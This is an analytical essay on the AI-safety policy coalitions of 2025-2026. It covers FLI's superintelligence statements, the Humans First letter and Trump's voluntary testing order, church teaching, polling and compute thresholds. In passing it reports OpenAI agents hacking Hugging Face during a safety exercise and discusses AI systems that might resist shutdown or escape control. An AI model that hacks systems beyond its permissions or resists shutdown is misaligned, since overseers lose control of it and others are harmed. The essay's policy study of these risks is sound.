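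Humans First, a conservative campaign group, sent the third text to President Trump on 15 May 2026. Its chair, Amy Kremer, is a Tea Party organiser who helped arrange the Washington rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. More than 60 Trump supporters signed, about three dozen of them church leaders, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* also names Miller, Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, and Jason Van Beek of FLI. The signatories asked Trump for an executive order requiring the government to test and approve "potentially dangerous" frontier systems (the most capable ones) before companies deploy them. Axios' *Scoop* reported that the prevailing view in the White House was against this, and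 that even officials who favoured testing had backed away from approval.

These rules would apply at different points in an AI system's life. FLI's statement would stop companies from developing superintelligence. The declaration contains a similar ban and would also require an independent review before anyone develops a highly autonomous system that people might not be able to control. The letter's rule would apply only when a company wants to deploy a model. If the misalignment argument is right, the danger begins earlier, while the company is still training and testing the system. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a safety exercise, so a rule about deployment would not have stopped them.

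### Reasons in the texts and reasons people gave

Above its statement, FLI lists concerns raised by the race to superintelligence, ranging from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to national security and "even potential human extinction". FLI includes loss of control in the list but does not explain there why it might happen.

The declaration's preamble, which FLI wrote itself (Future of Life Institute, *Keep The Future Human*, 2026), has a different emphasis. It begins with machines replacing people as carers, companions and workers while power passes to unaccountable institutions, and it doesn't mention extinction. The researchers' concern appears in the principles, one of which forbids companies to design AI systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves without human help or resist shutdown. But under the misalignment argument, a system might resist shutdown even if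 nobody designed it to, so a company could follow this principle in good faith and still build what the researchers fear.

The letter to Trump is even further from the misalignment argument. Gizmodo's *Steve Bannon Petitions Trump to Review New AI Models Before Their Release* quotes the letter's list of threats, which includes cybersecurity, financial systems, elections, biosecurity and the military. The signatories warned that AI could help someone design a bioweapon or break into critical infrastructure, and they objected to "unelected elites" experimenting on the public. These dangers come from people who use or own AI. None of the passages the press quoted concerns a system acting against its makers' wishes, and a model that obeyed every user perfectly would make several of the threats worse.

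The signatories' reasons vary more than the joint statements do. Hardin (2026) collected some of them for FLI in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, including three that do not depend on who owns the companies. Bengio wanted researchers to find out how to build systems that cannot harm people "whether through misalignment or malicious use". Stuart Russell pointed out that the developers themselves see a significant chance of human extinction. The actor Stephen Fry thought superintelligence would be a power that people could neither understand nor control.

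Bannon also talks about control, but he usually means control of the country, whereas Russell asks whether anybody could control the machine. Bannon used the word his way in an interview for Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion* (2026), where he called AI "the central issue of our time" and described its development as the most important event in the history of the species. An American government that took over the laboratories with the voters' approval would resolve that concern but not Russell's. But Bannon also said in the interview that "we are summoning the demon", an objection that would still apply if the government ran the laboratories, so it is hard to predict how he would respond to a takeover.

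His interviewer, a writer who co-founded an AI company, agrees that the quarrel is about concentrated power but draws the opposite conclusion. He belongs to a camp that wants anyone to be able to run and modify powerful models on their own computer, and he hopes that neither the United States nor China wins decisively. Distrust of a few large companies can therefore be a reason to spread the technology or to ban it. A researcher who fears loss of control would consider spreading it worse than the present situation.

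The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the main American federation of trade unions, is listed among the declaration's supporting organisations, but in a statement on the same page it endorses only "the spirit of the Principles". It wants work to be central to any debate about AI policy, and lists eight policies, such as stronger bargaining rights, copyright protection and a say for workers in AI research. None concerns superintelligence. The institute also says that AI has limits and does not supersede workers' knowledge and experience. The researchers start from the expectation that it eventually will. Both could be right, since the institute is mainly describing today's jobs. But a union that thinks superintelligence is unlikely has little reason to use its influence to get it banned.

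In some cases the signatories may not have the same technology in mind, a situation Andrew Critch calls a conflationary alliance. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained that AI will "groom our kids" and "turn us all into slop junkies" for advertising money, and added that this was what the big companies meant by superintelligence. He was describing consumer products, so for him the October statement was partly a petition against chatbots and video feeds. Mustafa Suleyman, the declaration's best-known recent signatory, announced a team at Microsoft in November 2025 to develop what he called "humanist superintelligence". He may think such a system would be safe enough to meet the declaration's conditions, while other signatories would expect the declaration to stop him.

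The signatories don't agree on whether they have asked for a ban. In FLI's October announcement, Max Tegmark, its president at the time, said that experts wanted to ban superintelligence. Russell said there that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures.

### What voters agreed to

Alongside the declaration, FLI published *New Poll* (2026), an online survey of 1,004 likely voters conducted on 19 and 20 February 2026. Some questions offered two opposing visions. In the first, AI serves people without replacing them, humans stay in charge, society prevents concentrations of power, children and privacy have strong protection, and companies answer for harm. In the second, AI advances fast without heavy rules, and markets decide what works. Respondents preferred the first by 80 per cent to 10, including 89 per cent of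 Kamala Harris's voters and 73 per cent of Trump's.

This question leaves the reasons open, as the declaration does. The first vision makes so many attractive promises that a voter could choose it for any one of them, and the result doesn't show which one mattered.

Other questions asked people whether they agreed with a single principle. On superintelligence, 69 per cent agreed that governments should prohibit its development until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, with strong public support. Another 9 per cent disagreed, and 22 per cent took neither side. That is strong support for so drastic a policy, but it is the lowest level of agreement that FLI reported for any individual principle. An off-switch for powerful systems had 83 per cent agreement, and criminal penalties for executives whose systems harmed children or caused a catastrophe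 had 77 per cent. The principle closest to the researchers' concern was slightly less popular than the ones that serve their allies, although the poll's margin of error of 4.7 points makes the smaller gaps unreliable. A simple random sample of 1,004 people would have a margin of about 3.1 points. The poll's margin is probably larger because the answers were weighted to match the electorate, and it corresponds to a random sample of about 435 people.

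FLI's October 2025 poll separated people who wanted a permanent ban from those who would accept superhuman AI once it was safe. The February question offered no permanent ban, so people from both groups could agree with it. Neither poll supports Tegmark's October claim that 95 per cent of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have counted everyone except the 5 per cent who favoured unregulated development as opponents of the race, including people who were undecided or wanted some regulation.

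### How a government could claim to have met the demands

The two conditions in FLI's statement appeal to different members of the coalition. Bengio and Russell want scientific consensus. Public support is closer to Bannon's demand that the American people decide, and a government or company could win it without making any progress on control. Cheap medicine, a popular president or a large advertising budget might be enough. FLI itself expects advertising to change minds, since it planned to spend up to $8 million on a campaign in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina (Hardin, 2026, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*).

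The statement requires both conditions, so public support alone would not be enough. It also sets only the earliest point at which the ban could end, which means people who never want superintelligence can sign it too. But nobody enforces the text on its signatories. An ally who cared only about the public's consent might consider the matter settled once a majority approved, even if scientists still disagreed.

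The condition on safety is much harder to meet without solving misalignment, though a small change of wording weakened it in the second text. The October statement requires consensus that superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably", while the declaration requires only consensus that it "can be done" that way. If researchers found a reliable but slow and expensive method of control, scientists could agree that superintelligence can be built safely while expecting some companies to skip the method. That would satisfy the declaration but not the statement. There is no sign that FLI intended the difference, and the signatories would probably notice it only when somebody relied on it.

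The declaration's larger weakness is that it doesn't rank its 33 principles. It calls for labels on AI-generated content, company testing of chatbots for their effect on suicidal users, and a ban on legal personhood for AI systems. Congress could enact all of these, and none would show whether a superintelligence was under control. A senator who voted for them could fairly claim to have enacted much of the declaration. That would satisfy some signatories, but others would still be waiting for the ban on superintelligence.

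Trump's response to the Humans First letter showed how weak a testing policy can be. On 21 May he cancelled the planned signing of an order on voluntary controls, which The Standard's *As Trump cheerleads for AI some in MAGA world fret* described as already watered down. On 2 June he signed an order that asks companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release but leaves them free to refuse, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The order asked for little new, since large companies had agreed to give the government early access to their models before the letter appeared, as Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026) reported.

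Not everyone on Trump's side thought the order fell short. In *AFPI Responds to New AI EO*, Mahmood (2026), speaking for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, praised it because testing would be "voluntary and timely" and would serve "complete AI dominance". Brendan Steinhauser, who had signed the letter, replied that companies "cannot be trusted to do the right thing voluntarily". California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* quotes him, along with Bernie Sanders, who thought the order did almost nothing to protect Americans. FLI's chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, called the order a step in the right direction but said in Future of Life Institute's *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026) that voluntary frameworks were not enough.

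The critics could reject the order together because the letter had asked for mandatory testing and approval, and the order clearly provided neither. If the letter had made a vaguer request for responsible AI, Trump could have claimed that he had granted it. Its specific demands make the letter the most useful of the three texts here, although it is the furthest from the misalignment argument.

If Trump had made testing compulsory, however, the allies would have had less to hold him to, because the demand as quoted sets no standard that a model must meet. Officials could test whether a model helps people make weapons or hack into banks, approve it because it refuses, and learn very little about its goals. Outsiders cannot easily judge how strict even the voluntary tests are. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) was still asking Trump, in a coalition letter, to publish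 the confidential framework behind the order.

A researcher could reasonably support compulsory testing anyway, because it would create an office with legal power to stop a release, and Congress might later extend that power to development. It is unclear how many of the letter's signatories would campaign for the extension after winning the tests.

### Speed, numbers and the split in Humans First

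The best argument for leaving reasons open is that it works quickly. FLI published the declaration five weeks after the New Orleans meeting, and union officials and evangelical pastors did not first have to agree on religion or the details of machine learning. thezvi reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would have worded the October statement differently but signed it to avoid a quarrel over small differences. If every signatory had insisted on their own reasons, there would have been many statements with few signatures each.

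Numbers also matter because FLI was trying to show politicians and the public how many prominent people opposed a rush to superintelligence. Until then, Tegmark told CBS News, the debate had mostly been "the nerds versus the nerds". A politician who fears looking eccentric or being attacked by his own side can see from a list that includes both Bannon and Susan Rice that this position has support on the right and the left, whatever their reasons for signing.

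In an earlier letter, from 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and advocacy nonprofit, asked people to acknowledge the risk of human extinction from AI but proposed no law. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it and went on building more capable systems. They had accepted the risk that worries researchers most, but this committed them to nothing in particular. FLI's signatories agree on much less about the danger but have all asked for a prohibition, which is a definite advance. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes them as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

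The disadvantage is that agreeing on a demand doesn't settle when to stop making it or what to do next. Humans First met this problem within weeks. CAIS created the group, lent it money and planned it as a nonpartisan movement with a left wing and a right wing. Kremer led the right, and Alexander McCoy, a progressive organiser, led the left. The group held its first town halls in March 2026. In April it became a purely conservative organisation, and the left wing began to form a separate one. In the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), Kremer said the joint version "just wasn't going to work" because the two sides operated differently and used different language.

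Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* suggests another cause. Investors and activists who wanted fewer rules for AI had attacked the group's links to progressives, and several of them had influence with Trump. Whichever cause mattered more, conservatives and progressives were able to sign the same statement but could not run an organisation together for two months. The damage was limited because both sides intended to keep campaigning. Joe Allen, who had helped start the group, left because he wanted it to stay nonpartisan.

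There were also signs of trouble over policy. Spitfire News attended a town hall in Manhattan where nearly everybody was worried about mass surveillance. Humans First was also supporting a Florida bill that would require a parent's permission for a child to use a companion chatbot. Enforcing such a law would probably mean checking users' ages, perhaps by making adults upload identity documents. Many people at the town hall could support protecting children and still oppose this method.

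By the summer the group had turned to data centres. In July, Republicans and Democrats in New Jersey protested together against one planned by the cloud company CoreWeave. Most of the protesters who spoke to Transformer knew little about Humans First beyond its name. They had a clear goal, which was to stop the data centre. But if they succeeded, the company could build elsewhere, and the town would have no further reason to campaign against superintelligence.

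Leaving the reasons open also let opponents supply their own. CAIS has received money from a foundation rooted in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and some conservatives concluded that Humans First was a progressive project in disguise. Kremer, who now leads the group, replied that it had taken no money from Dustin Moskovitz, the foundation's main backer, and that she was not for sale. She said she had joined because of stories about chatbots manipulating children and helping adults to commit crimes or take their own lives. Allen told Transformer that he had never believed AI would cause collective ruin, but had found the warnings compelling enough to build a movement on. Kremer said she had only learned what effective altruism was a couple of months earlier, which supports her claim to independence but also suggests that she and the group's creators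 had not talked much about why they each wanted to regulate AI.

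## Religious allies and how firm their reasons are

Churches look like the steadiest members of the alliance against superintelligence. They settled their beliefs about human beings long before computers existed, and a company can't use money to settle an objection based on the soul as it might compensate a worker for a lost job. This was roughly why dr_s, on LessWrong, trusted the Catholic Church more than he trusted Trump's followers. But the alliance needs churches to support a policy, and a church can keep a doctrine for centuries while changing its position on which laws the doctrine requires.

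### What the churches teach

*Antiqua et Nova* (2025), issued by the Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture and education, compares human and artificial intelligence. It teaches that a human being is a single union of body and soul, and that intelligence belongs to the whole person. People develop it through bodily experience and living with others, and its purpose is to seek truth and ultimately God. In its account, engineers use the word more narrowly, for a machine's ability to produce suitable outputs by whatever means. AI can therefore perform sophisticated tasks, but it lacks "the ability to think". The document mentions that some people foresee superintelligence, and that the possibility frightens some and pleases others.

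Pope Leo XIV, who took office a few months later, made AI the subject of his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, in May 2026. An encyclical is a letter in which a pope teaches in his own name, so it has more authority than a departmental note. A commentary also titled *Magnifica Humanitas* counts this added authority among the main advances on the earlier text. Leo's view of AI is much the same. In passages quoted in Engadget's *Pope Leo calls for AI to serve humanity and not concentrate power*, he wrote that AI systems often surpass human intelligence in speed and computing capacity, but have no moral conscience and "do not understand what they produce".

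Southern Baptists, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, have taught something similar in fewer words. Their Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC) published a statement of principles on AI in 2019 with more than 70 signatories. In June 2023, delegates at the Southern Baptist Convention's annual meeting in New Orleans passed a resolution on AI. The Baptist Paper's *SBC messengers adopt historic resolution on the ethics of AI* describes it as the first definitive statement on AI ethics by any national denomination. Baptist Standard's *SBC adopts resolution on AI and emerging technologies* quotes the delegates' declaration that "God alone has the power to create life."

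The misalignment argument is compatible with all of this. It requires only a system that can plan and act, not one with a soul, and Leo grants that a machine can outperform people without understanding anything. But a Christian could also find the same teaching reassuring. If a machine can never think, the fear of superintelligence may look like a mistake about what machines are. The Southern Baptists' 2019 statement offers somewhat similar reassurance. Its signatories expected AI to surpass many human abilities, but wrote that they did not fear the future, because nothing people create could thwart God's plan or supplant humanity. Anyone who takes that literally has a religious reason to discount the danger of extinction, whatever he thinks about the effects of chatbots on children.

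### What they ask governments to do

The texts are much less definite on policy. The Vatican note of 2025 recommended judging each use of AI in its own context and responding at every level of society as the effects become clearer. It appealed to subsidiarity, the Catholic principle that a higher authority should step in only where a lower one cannot manage. This approach is sensible for school software, but if the misalignment argument is right, it is a poor one for superintelligence, because by the time the effects were clear nobody could correct them. Subsidiarity could equally justify a worldwide ban, because no family, city or country could contain such a system alone.

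Pope Leo has moved towards international rules. His encyclical called for robust regulation and a slowdown, according to Boston 25 News' *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'*, an Associated Press report. On 30 October 2026 he told a meeting of AI experts at the Vatican that the most urgent need was for institutions with shared standards, independent oversight and clear accountability, according to AP's *Pope says most urgent challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework*. He also asked that day for a prohibition on lethal autonomous weapons, as Silverman (2026) reported in *Pope Leo says AI 'must be disarmed' ahead of weapons talks*. Governments were due to discuss those weapons in Geneva a month later.

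Pope Leo had an obvious opportunity to call for a ban on superintelligence at the Vatican meeting, which FLI co-sponsored, but press accounts of his speech mention no such call. At the meeting, Stuart Russell repeated that the developers themselves admit the danger of extinction, and Max Tegmark asked the Vatican for strong moral leadership, according to 24 Chasa's *Ватиканът събра водещи световни експерти по изкуствен интелект*, a Bulgarian article drawing on the Holy See's press office. Leo evidently shares some of their concern. He wrote on X that a reliable system is worth more than a very powerful one whose consequences nobody can foresee or control, and that people must "when necessary, reject its applications". His AI adviser Paolo Benanti had signed FLI's statement a year earlier, but that doesn't commit Leo to it.

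In *Let's disarm AI, says Pope Leo*, the campaign group PauseAI followed its report on the encyclical with an invitation to sign the call for a prohibition. But when Leo said in October that AI must be "disarmed", he was arguing that humans must make the decisions about life, freedom and the use of force, and he turned immediately to the weapons talks. A weapons treaty would not affect a superintelligence in a laboratory that had no weapons. The Vatican and safety researchers also use the phrase "existential risk" differently. According to Christian Today's *Vatican sees dangers in AI* (2025), the Vatican used it for weapons that can kill without direct human intervention, whereas safety researchers mostly use it for systems that escape control altogether. Campaigners who assume the pope means what they mean may count him as an ally on a question he hasn't answered.

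The Southern Baptists asked for still less. Their 2023 resolution calls for "the utmost care and discernment" in developing and using AI, and also welcomes its "unprecedented opportunities for advancement", so any AI company could say it agreed.

The president of the National Association of Evangelicals went much further when he endorsed the ban on superintelligence in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. Like Leo, the declaration also opposes legal personhood for AI systems. NDTV's *Pope Leo XIV Says AI Must Remain A Tool Under Human Supervision* (2026) quotes his objection in October that it could leave injured people confronting "a faceless entity". But the association's denominations and churches govern themselves, so its president cannot commit their members to a bill. Among Christian bodies, then, support for the demand closest to what FLI wants comes mostly from individual signatories,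 while the Catholic Church, which has the most developed teaching, has asked for oversight, a slower pace and a ban on certain weapons.

### St Paul and the White House accord

A column by James Poulos, a host at the conservative outlet BlazeTV, shows how far apart two Christians can end up. In The Blaze's *It's a big deal that the landmark new AI agreement is shockingly uneventful*, he praised the voluntary accord on safety controls that Trump and six technology executives signed in September 2026 for containing no new law.

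Poulos starts his argument with two groups that he thinks share an error. Some people fear that a machine given enough knowledge will come to life and dominate humanity, while others hope that it will come to life and that humans will merge with it and become a new Adam. Both assume that knowledge can create a living being. Poulos holds that only a being can have knowledge, so a machine brought to life by information would be a parody of life, like Frankenstein's monster.

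He then extends this to legislation. The frightened group wants new laws to stop the machines, but he thinks people who put their faith in written codes are making the same mistake of trusting text to do what only persons can do. He cites Paul's letter to the Romans, in which Christians are released from the law to serve in the new way of the Spirit, and the line "the letter kills, but the Spirit gives life" from 2 Corinthians. If the companies had handed the problem over to a statute, he argues, they would have handed over their responsibility too, whereas the accord leaves it with the people who signed it.

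Poulos has a point about compliance, since a company that has passed every required test may stop asking whether its system is safe. He also says he isn't encouraging lawlessness. But Paul was writing about how people become righteous before God, as Poulos partly concedes when he calls the point spiritual. Supporters of a ban don't claim that it would make anyone righteous, only that it would stop some companies from building something. Later in the same letter to the Romans, Paul calls the ruler God's servant, who carries a sword to punish wrongdoers. And if Poulos's argument were sound, it would count just as much against laws to protect children from chatbots, which many Christian conservatives want.

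The religious signatories who want a ban could accept much of what Poulos believes about God and machines. But Joe Allen regards the attempt to build a greater mind as blasphemy, which is a reason to forbid it. Poulos thinks the attempt must fail as an act of creation, and that the talk of new beings is a delusion good people should decline to share. The Christian ministers who asked the White House in 2025 not to slow the AI revolution presumably hold similar beliefs about creation. They all disagree partly about whether a machine without a soul could still take control, a factual question that scripture doesn't settle.

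### What could change their position

A new leader is unlikely to change the Catholic position soon, because popes usually serve for life and Leo is in his second year. The Vatican has also changed popes once since it began teaching on AI in detail, and its position held. Pope Francis called for a ban on autonomous weapons, and Leo has repeated the demand and expanded the teaching. Aleteia's *Armes autonomes, droit des robots* (2026) reported that Leo opened his October speech with a tribute to Francis's work on the subject. One handover between popes who broadly agreed is limited evidence, however. The Southern Baptist Convention is more changeable, because its churches send a new set of delegates every year. The delegates' resolutions express the opinion of one meeting and bind no congregation.

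Leo has not changed his position under pressure from Trump either. After Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, Leo told reporters on 28 September that experts' concerns were not "fake news" and that people should act on them. IBTimes UK's *Pope Leo's Warning About AI Weapons Reveals a Wider Divide* (2026) reports that the two had already quarrelled over the war in Iran, with Trump calling the pope "terrible for Foreign Policy".

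Experts may have more influence on the Vatican than politicians do. In the encyclical, Leo wrote that on many specific questions the Church claims no definitive opinion and welcomes serious debate among specialists. This may help Russell and Tegmark, but it may also help AI companies. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, appeared beside Leo when he presented the encyclical. In principle, researchers could persuade Leo either to support a ban or to consider one unnecessary, without him changing anything he wrote about the human person.

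A promise alone that AI will serve human dignity would not be enough for Leo. In remarks quoted in TGCOM24's *Papa Leone XIV*, he asked whether people will still be able to control these machines, and complained that they are in the hands of large companies that states struggle to control. He wants outsiders to be able to examine and challenge decisions about AI. A promise backed by inspectors might satisfy him, but then the inspectors' powers would matter a great deal. He has asked for "appropriate remedies for any harm caused", which makes sense for a biased hiring system or a defective weapon. Nobody could offer a remedy after losing control of a superintelligence, so an agency set up to remedy harm afterwards might act too late. A credible promise of care might be enough for the Southern Baptists, whose resolution asks for care.

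American religious groups may find a role in government discussions more tempting. Michael Toscano suggested to The Daily Signal that the White House create an AI council where religious Americans could talk to Trump's adviser Michael Kratsios. He thinks religious communities have built up wisdom over centuries that Silicon Valley lacks. In October 2026, Trump assigned his new Super Intelligence Force to engage with religious organizations, among other groups, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The force is also supposed to keep America in the lead.

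A pastor with this kind of regular access to officials could press them for a ban, but he could also learn to ask for things they are willing to give, such as protection for children or a ban on legal rights for machines. Both of those concessions would be real achievements on his own terms. Toscano's example is mildly encouraging. He also signed the Humans First letter demanding compulsory testing, so wanting a seat has not kept him from asking for something the White House disliked. But a pastor who depends on an invitation has less freedom than Leo, who can invite the companies and their critics to Rome himself.

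### Churchgoers and their leaders

Survey evidence on ordinary believers is thin. Baptist Press' *Lifeway, SBC leaders respond to research findings with AI in Christian ministry statement* describes a survey that asked American Protestant churchgoers whether AI's influence on Christianity concerned them. Twenty-eight per cent disagreed that they were concerned and 11 per cent were unsure, which leaves about 61 per cent who were. But the question was about Christianity, and a churchgoer who dislikes the idea of a chatbot writing sermons might have no opinion about superintelligence. Southern Baptist leaders also seem to have understood the concern as one about church life, since they responded with the Brentwood Statement, which is about AI in Christian ministry.

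Tim Estes, who runs a company that makes AI tools for children's online safety, told The Daily Signal that the populist, pro-family and national security camps together make up at least 80 per cent of Trump's base, and that none of them agrees with those who want AI to advance as fast as possible. He said the pro-family camp treats human dignity as its foundational principle. The 80 per cent figure is an advocate's estimate, and disagreeing with the industry is a much weaker position than wanting a ban.

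Many Catholics who voted for Trump might trust both him and Pope Leo, who disagree about whether the danger from AI is real. Some will follow the pope. Others heard Trump attack Leo over Iran before the two disagreed about AI, and may have learned to treat the pope's views on public affairs as one more political opinion. If so, the Vatican's steady position would help the alliance less in the United States, because the voters Trump is most likely to draw away are probably the ones least inclined to listen to Leo.

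### How quickly policy can change under the same doctrine

Southern Baptists have reversed their position on abortion law before. In 1971 the Convention asked its members to work for laws allowing abortion after rape or incest, in cases of severe fetal deformity, and where the mother's physical, mental or emotional health was at risk. In 1980 it called for a ban with a single exception, to save the mother's life, though delegates at both meetings believed in the sanctity of human life. Catholic policy has also changed, but more slowly. The Catechism of 1992 accepted the death penalty in cases of extreme gravity, and in 2018 Pope Francis declared it inadmissible in all cases on the ground of human dignity.

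Twenty-six years is a long time in AI, so the Vatican will probably keep asking for human control for as long as the alliance is likely to need it. The alliance would still have to persuade it to ask for a ban on superintelligence. Evangelical leaders have already asked for one, but their position could change faster. The Southern Baptists replaced one abortion policy with nearly its opposite in nine years, and an individual pastor can change his mind about superintelligence without a vote.

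## How wide the movement should be: the debate of 2025 and 2026

Southern Baptists changed which abortion laws they wanted while keeping the same doctrine. Campaigners against dangerous AI may also have to change their demands, because a law that would restrain AI companies one year may do little the next. Supporters who share the campaigners' reasons can see why the demands changed, but those who joined for other reasons may see no point in the new ones or may object to them. Since 2025, people who worry about misalignment have disagreed about how much this matters, and so about how widely their movement should recruit.

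### When the demand has to change

Anton Leicht made the fullest case for caution in September 2025, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. Leicht thinks members of a movement commit to vague ideas and specific demands, and judge the movement by whether it wins those demands. Leaders who drop a demand can look like traitors, and arguments about changing course often split the movement. A small circle of specialists can change its mind much more easily. He thinks AI safety needs that flexibility because nobody yet knows which laws would work best.

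Two months earlier, Leicht's *A Moving Target* had used the European Union's AI Act as an example. The Act's drafters started with rules for AI products in use. When general-purpose models became more important, they added rules for models trained with a very large amount of computing power. Then companies found that a finished model gave better answers if it worked on a question for longer, and officials had to adjust the rules again through a code of practice.

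The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. An American executive order, which Trump has since revoked, required companies to report on models above 10²⁶. Neither threshold includes inference, the computing a finished model does each time someone uses it. If campaigners had built a movement around a ban on training any model with more than 10²⁵ operations, the ban would not cover a model trained with 10²⁴, a tenth of the limit.

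In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord offers the rule of thumb that a tenfold increase in inference improves performance about as much as 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training. To match a model trained at the limit, the company would therefore need 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4, tenfold increases in inference, which is about 27 times as much. Using 10,000 times as much, or four tenfold increases, would improve performance as much as 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 tenfold increases in training. The company's model, though still legal, would then perform like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ operations, or 60 times the limit.

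Real gains are less regular than this. Ord notes that extra inference helps most with problems that have checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and that many methods stop improving after a while. He also reports, though, that OpenAI's o3 model made good use of 10,000 times as much computing as the company's smallest reasoning model. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* gives the example of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill was meant for the next generation of the most capable models, but it would probably not have covered o1-preview or o1-mini, the first models of this new kind.

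Legislators could respond by counting inference as well. Ord thinks this would be much harder to enforce, because the rule would no longer single out a few dangerous models and would depend on how people used each one. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, examined twenty ways of governing inference, such as monitoring how people use a model or making cloud companies check who their customers are. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use, but none would be adequate against a powerful state that ran the model itself. None of the government thresholds Ansari surveyed in September 2026 puts any duty on inference.

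Supporters of the original ban would not all react to a new one in the same way. Those who accept the misalignment argument should support it, because they worry about what a system can do, however it gained that ability. Someone who joined to stop a giant data centre near her town might not, since Ord points out that companies can spread inference over many smaller sites. A supporter who fears surveillance might oppose the new rule. Ansari warns that checking individual requests to a model intrudes on privacy much more than checking a training run does, which would trouble people like those at the Humans First town hall in Manhattan. The demand might even have to change back, because Ord expects training to start growing again if companies mostly use the extra inference to produce material for training new models.

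Suppose that in the hundred-seat legislature, the misalignment bloc, which has only 25 votes, always stays, while each of the three allied blocs independently has a 0.8 probability of accepting any one change to the bill. After two changes, the probability that any given allied bloc has stayed is 0.64. The bill's probability of passing is 0.90 after one change, 0.70 after two, and 0.52 after three.

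A ban on superintelligence avoids part of this problem because it specifies an outcome to prevent and leaves the technical limits open. Leicht had written that the safety movement had no goal as ambitious as leaving the European Union, and FLI published its call for a ban seven weeks later. Campaigners can keep demanding a ban through many changes in the technology. But officials enforcing it would need a measurable standard, which they would have to revise as the companies' methods changed. Some allies would then face the same choice over each revision.

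He also thinks campaigners lack a visible measure of success. Road-safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everybody could see whether fewer people were dying on the roads, but nobody can see the risk of extinction fall. The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 has since given campaigners something concrete to talk about, but supporters cannot judge from an incident like that whether the next law improves on the last.

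### What Brexit suggests

Leicht's example of a successful broad movement is the campaign for Britain to leave the EU, which won the 2016 referendum by uniting people who disliked the EU for many different reasons. He thinks it succeeded because it had a single policy, and that nobody could easily have led its supporters to another issue. As evidence, he cites the weak results in later years of UKIP, the party that had pressed for the referendum.

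A commenter on his essay disagreed, writing that less than a decade later the same coalition had reassembled under the same leader, who talked about migration and "control" and argued that elites had thwarted Brexit. The commenter argued that changing demands had not weakened the movement and may have helped it, and that a popular campaign to pause AI could likewise keep enlarging its goals and blame AI executives whenever it failed.

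Both of them have a point, because the coalition outlasted the policy. When the House of Commons voted on the terms of leaving in 2019, members who wanted a cleaner break with the EU helped to defeat the government's agreement three times. The supporters who later reunited did so largely because they distrusted the people in charge. A movement against AI could last for many years on the same distrust, but by then it might have little to say about misalignment. The commenter saw this too, and added that expanding goals seldom lead to good policy.

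### Opportunism and the populists

Leicht has also warned campaigners against changing their language to suit whoever is in power. *The Real Sycophancy Problem*, published in May 2025, criticised policy organisations that had grown up under President Biden and, once Trump returned, began to present their proposals as ways to beat China or secure American leadership. Leicht thought officials would see through the change and the organisations would lose their standing as independent experts. He added that Democrats might come to reject any policy that sounded Republican and repeal it when they regained power, and that organisations might stop developing good ideas that the current Congress would reject.

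When a group borrows slogans, others can also use them to justify policies the group opposes. Leicht's example is the Trump administration's decision to drop Biden's limits on AI chip exports. Officials justified it with talk of winning the AI race, which AI policy organisations had been repeating for months.

Leicht doesn't object to every appeal to conservatives. When a proposal fits their views, as with protecting workers from automation, he thinks campaigners should take advantage of that, preferably through people conservatives already trust. Dagan and Teles found the same thing in the campaign for prison reform. Leicht's objection therefore doesn't apply to Geoffrey Miller, who spoke to the National Conservatism conference as a conservative, though it might apply to a safety researcher who copied his speech.

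The warning matters less to people who expect superintelligence soon. Leicht concedes that someone who expects AI to improve itself very rapidly within a few years might justifiably dismiss most of his argument, since there would be no later administration to worry about. He thinks this scenario is too unlikely to justify reckless opportunism. Many people who accept the misalignment argument think it is much more likely than he does, so they can agree with him about how politics works and still decide to take the risk.

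In *The Devil You Know* (October 2025), Leicht argued that the tech right would probably lose its influence over Trump only if AI became a major public issue. The White House would then want to please voters angry about AI, and right-wing populists with a poor understanding of the technology would replace the tech right. He expected them to restrict exports, slow the use of AI in ways that eventually hurt workers, and push the development that matters most for safety into secrecy.

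Leicht called the populists' support for safety measures "incidental". Senator Josh Hawley had joined Richard Blumenthal in proposing strict rules for AI companies, but Leicht thought that sponsoring a bill with little chance of passing was weak evidence of how a politician would govern. His doubt resembles the worry that the populists' loyalty to Trump would outweigh their fear of AI, except that he expected trouble even if they stayed in the coalition and won.

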